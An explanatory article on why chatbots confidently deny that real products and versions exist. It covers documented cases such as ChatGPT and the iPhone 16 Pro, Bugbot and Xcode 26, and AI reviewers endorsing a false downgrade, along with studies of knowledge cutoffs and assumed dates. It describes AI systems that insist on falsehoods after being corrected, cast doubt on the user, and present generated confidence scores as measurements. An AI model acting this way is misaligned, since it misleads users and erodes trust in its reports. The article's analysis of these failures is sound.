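# Confident factual errors by chatbots about technical specifications, and why they persist in recent models

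## What chatbots get wrong about products and specifications

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions with a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow others. People ask them which phone to buy, which version of a program to install and whether a piece of code will run. Most of the answers are right, but sometimes a chatbot tells a customer that a phone already on sale has not been released, or tells a programmer that the software version on their own machine does not exist. Other answers give an old price for a real product or describe a product that nobody has ever made. Journalists and researchers usually call all of these errors "hallucinations", a general term for false output that a model presents as fact.

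These errors have persisted through several generations of models. The most blatant examples date from 2025, when models were much weaker, but milder ones appeared in the summer of 2026.

### Three false denials from 2025

A false denial is an answer in which a model states that a real product, version or identifier does not exist. In June 2025, Mat Gallagher, the editor-in-chief of a technology site, was preparing an article praising ChatGPT's search function when he encountered one. He instead published *ChatGPT doesn't believe the iPhone 16 Pro exists* (T3, 2025). He had asked for the best phone for a middle-aged man, and ChatGPT recommended the iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max. When he asked whether there was a newer model, ChatGPT replied that the iPhone 16 was "expected in Fall 2024".

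Fortune (2024) covered the iPhone 16 and its A18 chip on 10 September 2024. Long afterwards, ChatGPT was still telling Gallagher that the iPhone 16 Pro had not been released. He replied that he had reviewed the phone and pointed ChatGPT to his review. It answered, "It seems there might be some confusion here!" and repeated that the phone "has not officially been released". When he asked for a picture, ChatGPT said no confirmed images existed because Apple had not announced the device.

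It is not entirely clear whether ChatGPT was searching the web when it gave the wrong answer about the phone. Gallagher was testing ChatGPT search, and his earlier request for the best electric cars of 2025 returned links to websites, but the answer about the phone came with no sources. A plainer query, just for the best phone, then brought up the iPhone 16 series with pictures. Most likely, ChatGPT could have searched but did not do so in the conversation that went wrong. The content of the replies also suggests this. OpenAI gave 1 October 2023 as the end of the training data for GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT offered at the time, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026). Text from before that date covers the launch of the iPhone 15 and mentions the iPhone 16 only as a forecast. But T3 does not name the model that answered, so GPT-4o is a guess.

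The other two cases come from programmers. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, also offers Bugbot, a tool that automatically reviews pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments on likely bugs. In June 2025 a user submitted a change that switched a program from Anthropic's claude-3-5-sonnet-latest to the newer claude-sonnet-4-20250514. Bugbot flagged the new name as invalid on the grounds that "Claude 4" does not exist, and predicted that calls to the model would fail. The user copied Bugbot's comment into a forum post titled *FALSE BUG*.

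Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 about a month earlier, and the last eight digits of the model's name give a date, 14 May 2025. Bugbot also objected that the name broke Anthropic's naming conventions. This was partly right, since the number came before the word "sonnet" in Anthropic's earlier names and comes after it in this one. Anthropic's public list of models or a single test call would have settled whether the name was valid. The user suspected that Bugbot ran on an older model and that its instructions did not include the current date, a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

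A few months later Bugbot did the same with Apple's software. *Cursor Bugbot doesn't know iOS / Xcode 26 exists* describes an app that checked whether a phone ran iOS 26 or later. Bugbot commented on every pull request with such a check that iOS 26 "doesn't exist". Another file in the project specified version 26.0.1 of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. Bugbot objected that current Xcode versions were "typically in the 15.x-16.x range", attributed the number to confusion with iOS development kit versions, and warned that the build would fail.

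Both versions were real. A developer's blog posted Apple's release notes for *Xcode 26* (2025), which includes the iOS 26 development kit, on 16 September 2025, and those for *Xcode 26.0.1* (2025) nine days later. The notes were public, so a reviewer with web access could have checked both numbers in seconds. The complaint is undated, but it falls between two threads on the same forum, *BugBot comments are hidden but not resolved when outdated* and *Receiving "There is an available update"*, from users running Cursor builds of 21 and 29 October 2025. It therefore probably dates from late October, when Xcode 26 had been out for more than a month.

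Neither programmer had to stop work; both ticked the box for "Cursor works, but with this issue". Gallagher got a correct answer from ChatGPT by changing his wording, but Bugbot repeated the iOS 26 complaint on every pull request that contained the check.

### What current models still do

The most recent well-documented case of AI tools denying that a real version of a product exists dates from March 2026. It involved actions/checkout, a small component that copies a project's code onto the machine that will test it. In *Fix claude-code-review checkout action version*, the developer justin808 (2026) proposed replacing version 6 of the component with version 4, claiming that version 6 did not exist. Three AI reviewers endorsed the mistake. Bugbot's summary called version 6 non-existent, Greptile agreed and gave the change a confidence score of five out of five, and Claude called the change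 a "straightforward, correct fix". It was merged the next day.

Another project's routine upgrade, *chore(deps): update actions/checkout action to v6*, shows that version 6 existed. The "fix" took the reviewed project back two major versions. The description of the change already stated that version 6 did not exist, and the three reviewers could see it. They may have been repeating it, so their errors can't be counted as independent. Still, none of them caught the claim, although the component's list of releases is public on GitHub, where the review took place.

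From July 2026 onward, there seem to be no cases as well documented as these of a current model denying that a real product exists, but there is an example of outdated advice. In Android Authority's *I asked ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini to pick the best smartphone* (19 July 2026), a phone reviewer gave three chatbots the same prompt. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, chose Google's Pixel 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the iPhone 17, both current phones. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the Pixel 9 Pro XL and gave the Galaxy S25 an honourable mention, both phones from an earlier generation. Gemini updated its list after the reviewer explained that it was 2026.

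Gallagher's conversation had also begun with the chatbot recommending last year's phone. The denial came only when he asked about something newer. An outdated recommendation may be a milder form of the same fault, in which the chatbot omits the newer product and nobody has yet asked about it. In July 2026, unlike in Gallagher's conversation, one sentence was enough to correct the chatbot.

*AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, a broader check run that month by the trade site Search Engine World, put 50 questions to 15 assistants in both German and English, using the default consumer settings. The correct answers to 44 of the questions, which covered prices, office-holders, laws and product generations, had recently changed. The other six questions were controls whose answers had not changed. The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers, all of them on the changed facts.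 The site reports this as 16 percent of all 1,500 answers, including the controls. The share is about 18 percent of the 1,320 answers on changed facts.

Several of the errors were about products. Alibaba's Qwen, asked in German, called the iPhone 16 series Apple's current line "as of July 2026", ten months after the iPhone 17 came out. Asked in English on the same day, it answered correctly. The hardest question was the current version of Android, on which 10 of the 15 assistants were out of date in German and 8 in English. Claude gave no outdated or wrong answers, ChatGPT gave 8 out of 100, and Microsoft's Copilot gave 52 even though it visibly ran web searches. One person scored the answers from what each product displayed on screen, and calls the counts directional. They are enough to show that the problem persisted in July 2026, but too rough to rank the assistants finely.

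Chatbots do not always make such errors. In late August, just after Google had launched the Pixel 11, the same phone reviewer tried again for Android Authority's *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude to pick the best Pixel* (2026). ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all discussed the new phone sensibly and disagreed only about whether to buy it. But the prompt had told them to consider "the recently released Pixel 11 series", so they did not have to find out for themselves that a newer phone existed, which is where Gemini had gone wrong in July.

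### Four kinds of error

The cases so far are mostly denials, but a model can go wrong about a product in four ways:

- False denial: the model states that a real product, version or identifier does not exist. Bugbot's remark about "Claude 4" is an example.
- False acceptance: the model describes something that does not exist as if it were real. Walker (2026), in *Desperate For Duskbloods News?*, reported that chatbots were presenting Reddit users' joke posts about *The Duskbloods*, an unreleased video game, as hard fact.
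- Misread identifier: the model takes a real name or number for a different product, or for a typing error. Bugbot did this when it explained Xcode 26.0.1 away as a muddled iOS number.
- Wrong figure: the model has the right product and gives a false value for one of its properties. In Search Engine World's test, the French company Mistral's assistant priced the Deutschlandticket, a German public transport pass, at €49 a month in 2026, when it cost €63.

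One answer can contain more than one of these kinds of error. The Xcode comment denied that a version existed and also misread its number. The distinction still matters because fixing one kind can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

When a chatbot falsely denies that a product exists, it is missing information that any current source would provide. Newer training data helps only until the next launch. A more lasting fix is for the chatbot to look up a product's name before denying that it exists, or at least to say that the product may have come out after the model's training ended.

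None of that helps much with false acceptance. Nobody publishes a page announcing that a product does not exist, so newer data doesn't help, and a search can do harm if the only pages that mention the product are jokes or rumours. The model needs to judge its sources and be able to report that it found nothing reliable. Training a model to trust users when they mention unfamiliar products will reduce false denials, but it will probably also produce more invented specifications for products that users have imagined or misremembered. Training it to doubt every unfamiliar name has the opposite effect. To avoid both errors, the model should check whether the product exists or admit that it does not know.

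Even a careful search may not correct a misread product identifier. If the model has silently changed one model number to a neighbouring one, it will find an authentic page and accurately report the specifications of a product the user does not own. It helps to keep the name exactly as the user typed it, match it character by character against the manufacturer's list, and ask the user which product they mean when two fit.

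When a chatbot gives a wrong figure for a real, correctly named product, someone can find the error only by comparing the figure with a data sheet or price list. Wrong figures may also have more than one cause. Mistral's €49 was the correct price in 2024. In the same test, Perplexity's assistant gave the German basic tax allowance as €12,816, which matches neither the 2026 value of €12,348 nor the 2025 value of €12,096. Newer data would correct the outdated price, but it is less clear that it would correct the tax figure.

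Some errors only partly fit this scheme. Android Authority's *We tried Gemini's new Device Help feature on the Pixel 11* (2026) describes an experimental feature in which Gemini helps owners with the phone it is running on. In the site's test, Gemini gave inconsistent instructions for a function called Magic Capture. No number was involved, but the error is closest to a wrong figure because Gemini had the right product and gave false or contradictory details about what it does.

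### How a chatbot comes to answer from memory

Chatbots with internet access can still say that the iPhone 16 has not been released, and the explanation begins with how they are trained. Developers train a model on a large part of everything people have published. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually followed would get a higher probability next time. After training, the weights hold a great deal of information, including the order in which Apple released its phones.

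A model's memory is what it can state from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents. It does not contain a separate record of each product and its release date. If thousands of articles from early 2024 discuss the iPhone 16 as an upcoming product, the model learns to describe it that way, and its weights do not change when Apple starts selling the phone.

A model's training data also ends at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. The gadget magazine Stuff attributes this mostly to cost. A training run takes weeks or months and a lot of computing power, so companies train in batches and release each result as a new version. The cutoff a developer states can differ from the date at which the model's knowledge thins out, and both can differ from the date the model gives when asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has training data up to 1 December 2025. Products often stay in service long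 after their cutoff. GPT-4o, whose training data predates October 2023, remained available in ChatGPT until February 2026, more than two years later.

Grounding Page's *The knowledge gap of AI models* describes an April 2026 test of nine models without web access. Asked about recent products, appointments and events, the models often gave answers that were one to two years out of date. The site ran the test itself, and its headline finding summarizes many different questions, but the lag is about what the dates above would suggest.

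After this training, a model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies until it reliably answers what people ask. This stage affects how the model answers far more than which facts it has learned. The model can also learn abstention at this stage, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing.

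The company running a chatbot usually places a text called the system prompt before the conversation, which may give the assistant's name, its tasks and today's date. Without a date, a model has to infer the present from its training data, and it tends to place the present in the last months before the training cutoff. The model's own name isn't automatically available to it either. In the forum thread *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, Cursor's staff explained that models reached without a system prompt lack this information, which is why chatbots sometimes misname themselves. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, for example, a model that a user had selected as Claude Opus 4.5 introduced itself as Claude Sonnet 4.

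A model with a search tool can request web pages, and the system then adds their text to the conversation for the model to use. According to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), published in CJR by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, the big services do not search on every question because searching costs money and takes time. An automatic routing system determines when to search, and the companies do not disclose how it does so.

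The Tow Center's example is about news, but the mechanism is the same. In January 2026 the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the American capture of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, hours after it happened. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen." *Wired* attributed the answer to the model's training cutoff of September 2024. But when the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. The CJR article therefore blames the decision about when to search and calls the failure a product defect. That seems right but incomplete, because the cutoff still explains why ChatGPT was wrong when it didn't search.

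Gallagher's afternoon with ChatGPT fits this account well. The model's training data ended before the launch, one question did not trigger a search, and a shorter one apparently did. The account does not explain why ChatGPT stuck to its answer after he had told it about the launch. A model can use what a user writes in the conversation, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did when given the year, but nothing guarantees that it will rely on that over its training data. Google's Gemini 3 once denied in much the same way that the year was 2025.

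### What "confident" means

"Confident" here describes the wording of such an answer, not whether the model was internally certain. The text contains no sign of doubt, and a reader cannot tell it from a correct answer.

A chatbot's wording can sound more certain than the model's probabilities justify, because the model has to choose one continuation as it writes. Suppose that, halfway through a sentence about the iPhone 16, a model gives a probability of 55 percent to "has not been released" and 45 percent to "is available now". (The numbers are invented, and a real model would work token by token.) If it writes the first, the reader sees the same flat statement as if the probability had been 99 percent, unless the model has learned to express its uncertainty in words.

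Hedging words don't reliably signal doubt either. ChatGPT told Gallagher that there "might be some confusion", and Bugbot wrote that the Xcode number "appears to be" a mix-up. Both phrases sound tentative, but they cast doubt on the user, while the claim that the product does not exist is unqualified. Perplexity went further in the Maduro case, telling *Wired* that the premise of the question had no support in credible reporting and that any such claims probably came from misinformation. The CJR article raises the concern that replies like this will persuade people that someone has misled them. That concern seems fair, because a person who has just read a true news report comes away trusting it less.

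"As of" dates and scores can mislead in the same way. Qwen attached "as of July 2026" to a product line that was by then a year out of date. Greptile gave five out of five to a downgrade of actions/checkout that rested on a false claim. The product generated that score as part of its text, though it looks like a measurement.

### How much the cases prove

Most of what people know about these errors comes from users who ran into one and posted about it. Such reports show that an error happens but not how often, because users rarely post when a chatbot reviewing code correctly recognises a version number. A lack of new reports also does not show that an error has gone away, since people may have stopped finding it remarkable.

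It is sometimes unclear whether a chatbot made an error at all. On 9 September 2026, MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Details Purportedly Leaked By Verizon's AI Assistant* (2026) covered screenshots in which the American phone company's chatbot appeared to list features of Apple's unannounced iPhone 18 Pro, including an A20 Pro chip. MacRumors could not reproduce the exchange and acknowledged that someone might have altered the images. Verizon told the site that the supposed leak was untrue. The published facts do not establish whether the chatbot invented the specifications or the screenshots were a hoax. Failure to reproduce the exchange is weak evidence of a hoax, since Gallagher's result changed with a few words and Qwen's changed with the language.

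Measuring an error rate requires fixing the questions in advance and counting the failures. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, published a study that did this for news. In February 2026, researchers put 2,100 same-day news questions to six commercial chatbots and collected 12,600 responses. Many of the chatbots got more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, but their reliability fell sharply when the premise of a question was slightly off. The percentages do not carry over to phones or software versions, but the weakness is relevant to both. When a user asks about a product newer than the model's training data, the premise is sound, but judged against that data alone, the question looks mistaken.

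## Training cutoffs and the date a model assumes it is

A model can have three different knowledge cutoffs. The stated cutoff is the date the developer publishes, the self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked, and the effective cutoff is the date after which its measured knowledge declines. The effective cutoff can vary by subject. Anthropic states a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose name Bugbot rejected, but the model gave April 2024 when asked. In a test on dated news questions, its scores fell twice, in February 2023 and in December 2024.

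Even a developer's own documentation can give two cutoff dates for one model. A table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page from September 2026, gives February 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the same model learned from data up to July 2025. Anthropic distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff" from a "training data cutoff", so the pages don't contradict each other. But a customer checking whether Haiku 4.5 can discuss a phone launched in April 2025 would draw opposite conclusions from them.

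### Why knowledge thins out before the stated date

People keep writing about a product for years after its launch. If a phone goes on sale two weeks before the training data ends, the data contains two weeks of reviews and perhaps a year of rumours. For a phone launched two years earlier, it contains two years of comparisons, repair guides and forum threads. Both phones launched before the stated cutoff, but the model was trained on far more text about the older one.

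Training data also contains a lot of old text that looks new. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. Text that closely resembles the training data gets a lower score. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. The month whose versions had the lowest perplexity was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

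For some models this date was years too early. The developers of RedPajama, an open model from 2023, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, yet the model best matched the articles as they stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data, which is public, and found that more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Most of this older text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contains many pages that nobody has updated since 2016, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites.

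Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many. Cheng and colleagues found pairs of documents that differed only in spacing, and others that were successive versions of one article. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained Wikipedia text from elsewhere. The Pile, an older dataset, included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design. Models trained on it sharply matched Wikipedia as of March 2020, while models trained without the duplicates matched an earlier date, and less sharply.

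So how often a version of a fact appears matters as well as how recent it is. This probably explains some wrong figures about real products, such as Mistral's outdated price for the Deutschlandticket, since pages with the old price stay online after the price goes up. However, the models in *Dated Data* are old, and the leading companies publish too little about their training data for outsiders to repeat the count. Those companies may have become better at weighting recent text.

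### Dating a model's knowledge with news questions

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which the companies behind the big chatbots mostly don't offer. Another method is to ask about events whose dates are known and see where the correct answers stop. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news articles, and the researchers selected by hand those that nobody could have answered before the event. This ruled out questions about the date of a public holiday, for example, but allowed one about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

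Each model was instructed to answer the questions without speculating and to write "I don't know" where appropriate. A second model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 by how well it matched the reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on 500 questions. An algorithm then looked for changepoints, dates at which the average score shifts abruptly. It splits the series of scores into segments in which scores stay close to the segment's average, with a penalty for each additional split so that random ups and downs don't count as changes. The number of changepoints is not fixed in advance, so a model can have several.

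The dates often disagreed with what the developers and the models themselves gave:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Detected changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
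| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 out of 2 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later ones. It refused to answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by being evasive, 28.7 percent of the time in the first period, 46.8 percent in the second, and 95.1 percent in the third. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic trained the model on a broad set of data up to early 2023 and later added a more limited selection.

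There are two reasons to doubt that reading of the first drop. If each refusal scored zero, the questions that Claude Sonnet 4 answered earned an average of about 1.75 points both before and after February 2023, so the model was declining to answer more often rather than getting more of its answers wrong. Also, more than a dozen of the 35 models in the comparison, from nine developers, have a changepoint in that same month. Nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a phase of training at the same time. A change in the mix of questions, or in the public web data that all of them use, seems at least as likely. The evidence from the December 2024 drop is much stronger, because correct answers nearly disappear then and the date is within weeks of Anthropic's own.

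GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, behaved worse where products are concerned. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 after September 2023, but its refusals rose only from 5.9 to 32.2 percent. It still answered about two-thirds of the questions, mostly wrongly, despite the instruction not to speculate. Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined only 12.6 percent of the questions after its changepoint, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 percent. When a customer asks about a new phone, one model can therefore decline to answer while another with equally old training data describes the phone anyway.

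The self-reported dates are mostly too early, in GPT-OSS-120B's case by two years even compared with the detected changepoint. A model has no record of its own training, so it must produce this date the same way it produces any other fact. Two other models in the comparison also gave September 2021, which was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. They may be repeating a sentence that early ChatGPT users posted widely online. A date that is too early at least encourages caution, since a model that relied on it would overestimate how many products are newer than its training data. However, Claude Sonnet 4's reported cutoff of April 2024 would lead it to deny knowledge of several months of events that it could partly discuss.

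News questions are a fairly rough guide to how chatbots handle questions about products, because a major shooting or an election result appears in thousands of articles within a day, while a new revision of a circuit board may get one data sheet. The benchmark can also misgrade answers that were once true. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a question about the date of the boxer George Foreman's death, in March 2025. The grading model might give a high score to a reply that Foreman was still alive "as of 2025" because it sounds reasonable. Outdated answers about phones also sound reasonable because they were once true.

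### What models claim to know

Asking a model for its cutoff date is a crude way to test its view of its own knowledge. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this fact by fact with FinDendro, a benchmark published on 30 October 2026. It contains 2,226 dated American financial facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly figures such as inflation and interest rates, month-end share prices, and Federal Reserve decisions. In one version of each question, the model must pick the correct value from a list. In another, it must also say whether it knows the answer or is guessing, by choosing an option that combines a value with one of those statements.

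A model can easily get some of these facts right without knowing them. Unemployment often barely changes from one month to the next, so repeating last month's figure works well. Qian and colleagues left such cases out of the accuracy score and adjusted for the Federal Reserve's tendency to leave interest rates unchanged. Blind guessing would be right about 27 percent of the time on the remaining 1,340 facts.

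OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 76 percent of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38 percent of all 2,226 facts. When it said it did not know, it still chose the correct value 61 percent of the time. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed 55.51 dollars. The mismatch was largest for share prices, where it answered 59 percent correctly but claimed to know only 5 percent.

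Some of this may be reasonable caution. A model can learn a number well enough to pick it out of four options but not well enough to state it unprompted, and a person who is right 61 percent of the time might also say "I'm guessing". GPT-5 also did not claim to know any of the controlled facts from after the third quarter of 2024. Its measured knowledge ended in that quarter, which is also when OpenAI's stated cutoff falls.

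The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on financial facts dropped to the level of guessing after the middle of 2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff of December 2023. The model kept claiming to know such facts for another seven quarters, until early 2023. Two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family claimed to know roughly 70 percent of the facts but got 36 or 37 percent right.

The Llama result also shows how much an effective cutoff depends on the subject. LLMLagBench found drops for the same model in February and September 2023, well after its financial knowledge ended. The methods may explain part of the difference, since Llama was never very good at the financial questions and a weak signal is hard to date. But the gap between Llama's knowledge and its claims was still six or seven quarters when Qian and colleagues changed their thresholds.

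None of the questions were about products. Every month has an inflation rate, so the benchmark has no questions where the subject might not exist and a model could deny that it does. The benchmark also supplies four possible answers, which chatbot users usually don't. The study is still a good reason not to treat a model's "I know this" or "I don't know this" as a reliable measure of what it knows, even if the model is strong.

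### The year a model assumes

A model could make up for some of its missing knowledge by working out how much time has passed. If its training data ends in June and today is December, there are probably new phones. But the model needs the right date, and it may not have it or accept it, as when Gemini 3 denied that it was 2025. Operators usually put the date in the system prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study from August, examined how far this date influences a model.

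Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the year a model assumes in two ways. The first uses verb tense. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". For every year in a range, they compared the combined probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The tense-based year is the first in which the present and future forms outweighed the past forms. This method doesn't require the model to mention the current date. For the second measure, they asked for the year directly with ten prompts, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year, and averaged the answers.

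In 13 models that had not been post-trained, the tense-based year was on average ten months from the end of the training data. van Adrichem and colleagues compared this with the perplexity method from *Dated Data*, which was off by 2.7 years on average. They treat the difference as an improvement in accuracy, but the two methods may be measuring different things. For the small open model OLMo 2 1B, whose data ends in December 2023, the tense method gave 2023, while the perplexity method, applied to Wikipedia articles, gave October 2018. A model can thus correctly treat recent years as past while much of its encyclopedic knowledge is five years older.

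The stated year, the model's answer to the direct question, comes from a later stage of training. Before post-training, OLMo 2 1B's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first round of post-training on sample conversations, every prompt that produced a year gave 2023. The model settled on 2021 when the researchers removed the examples that contained years, and answered 2223 when they instead added 200 to every year. The conversations had taught it both to answer consistently and which year to give.

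They then tried to change the model's assumed year with a system prompt. They further trained OLMo 2 1B on conversations headed by a line giving the current year as 2023, then replaced 2023 in that line with each year from 1900 to 2250. The year the model stated matched the prompt in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7 percent. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, for example, the model also gave it as 1988 but used verb tenses as if it were about 2022. Without the further training, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 percent.

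Other ways of changing the year had similar problems. After post-training on conversations with shifted years, the stated year matched seven of eight targets and came within a year of the eighth, but the tense-based year exactly matched only one. Editing the weights directly moved the tense-based year to within six years of each target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. The two years seem to depend on different mechanisms inside the model. The researchers found a small part of the model's internal state, tied to the written year, that determined the verb's tense, but they found no such consistent location for the stated year.

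This suggests that adding today's date to a system prompt will usually get the chatbot to state the right date but may not change everything that depends on it. A chatbot could correctly tell a customer that it is December 2026 and then describe a phone from 2025 as upcoming. FinDendro found something comparable in a much stronger model. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to respond as if it were answering on a past date, its claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, but its accuracy barely moved, from 76 to 75 percent. The instruction changed what GPT-5 said about its knowledge but not the knowledge itself, and giving a model today's date likewise can't add a missing product to its weights.

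Operators need not worry too much about the 1.7 percent figure, because most of the 351 target years were unrealistic, and a chatbot in service needs to shift the year it assumes by only a year or two. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, both measures came out at 2029. Across all targets, the tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030, a range that may be wide enough for the small adjustments real systems need.

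Larger models also did better in some cases. The study tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The 9-billion and 27-billion versions of Qwen 3.5 both adopted the stated year every time, but the larger version adopted the tense-based year in 53.3 percent of cases, compared with 1.1 percent for the smaller one. However, the 27-billion version of Google's Gemma 3 adopted the stated year in only 29.6 percent of cases and did worse than the 12-billion version on both measures. The study did not include the leading commercial models, which could well behave differently.

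It did not include products either. The closest test was a side experiment with 29 named events, using prompts such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to the 2028 Games. A model that connected each event with its date, and the date with the right tense, should have used more future verbs for events after its training data. The four OLMo 2 models tested did not, and they preferred the past tense throughout. A phone's name usually contains no year, so how a model handles "In 2026 there" may be a poor guide to how it handles "the Pixel 11".

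### From the cutoff to the last day of use

Much of the problem comes from the gap between the end of a model's training data and the time people use it. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, that it released the model on 1 September 2026, and that it will not retire it before 1 September 2027. The model's knowledge was therefore already two months out of date at release and will be fourteen months out of date by the earliest retirement date. If people use it evenly over that year, the average question will come eight months after its training data ends.

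Google launched the Pixel 11 in August 2026, within those first two months. Any text about the phone in Fable 5.1's training data must date from before the launch, so at release the model was in the same position with the Pixel 11 as GPT-4o was with the iPhone 16. The same will be true of every phone, graphics card and software version that comes out before September 2027.

Two months is a short delay between a model's training cutoff and its release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the cutoff of the previous Fable model and 9 June 2026 as its release date. The delay was similar for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives its cutoff as 30 April 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* records its launch on Amazon's cloud service on 8 September. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, retired it on 15 June 2026.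 The ages below count from the end of the month in which the training data stops.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Retirement | Age at release | Age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2026 | nearly 4 months | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | June 2027 at the earliest | 4 months | at least 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (Amazon) | April 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 at the earliest | 4 months | at least 16 months |
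| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 at the earliest | 2 months | at least 14 months |

These are stated cutoffs, so they give the smallest plausible gap. The model is further behind on subjects where its effective cutoff is earlier.

Switching to each new model on its release day only partly closes the gap between the model's training cutoff and the current date. A customer who moved to Fable 5 the day it came out started with a gap of about four months, which grew to seven by the end of August. Moving to Fable 5.1 cut it to two. By early December it was back to five, and upgrading again would not have reduced it, because Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the cutoff of Fable 5.2 too. Each round of new training data adds products that the last model lacked, but manufacturers launch others before customers can use the new model, so the problem persists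 even as models improve. Claude Fable 5.1 may have learned about Claude Sonnet 4 and Xcode 26 from thousands of pages, but those pages don't help it answer questions about products released in July.

Cheaper models can have even older knowledge cutoffs. In September 2026, Anthropic's comparison table still listed Haiku 4.5 as the company's fastest model, with a reliable knowledge cutoff nineteen months earlier. Companies tend to choose small, fast models for high-volume work, and customers generally can't see which model a shop's chatbot uses.

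Anthropic has had to address this gap for its own products. In August, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, whose stated cutoff is May 2026. In it, Anthropic tells the model that it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, suspended access three days later because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic adds that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice", and instructs it not to deny the suspension and to check for newer information when it can search. Anthropic evidently did not expect the model to answer correctly if given only today's date. Such a notice works for a few events that users are likely to ask about, but an operator can't write one for every product launched since May.

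## How product names and version numbers are misread

A notice in the system prompt or a search result helps only if the model connects it with the product the user meant, which requires reading the name correctly. Product names are difficult for a language model because the names of two real products can differ by a single character, and manufacturers change their naming rules without warning.

### How a tokenizer cuts up a name

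A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list, so a language model receives these numbers rather than the characters of a name. OpenAI's tokenizer first applies a fixed rule that separates letters, punctuation and digits, and takes digits from the left in groups of up to three. It then keeps each piece whole if it has its own entry in the list, and otherwise cuts it into smaller pieces.

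The rules for several model families appear in docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, which documents an independent copy of OpenAI's tokenizer. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 group digits in threes, while Qwen 2 takes them one at a time. Applying the first step by hand gives these pieces:

| Name | Digits in groups of up to three | Digits one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 7950X3D | 795 · 0 · X · 3 · D | 7 · 9 · 5 · 0 · X · 3 · D |
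| 9950X3D | 995 · 0 · X · 3 · D | 9 · 9 · 5 · 0 · X · 3 · D |
| IBR1700 | IBR · 170 · 0 | IBR · 1 · 7 · 0 · 0 |
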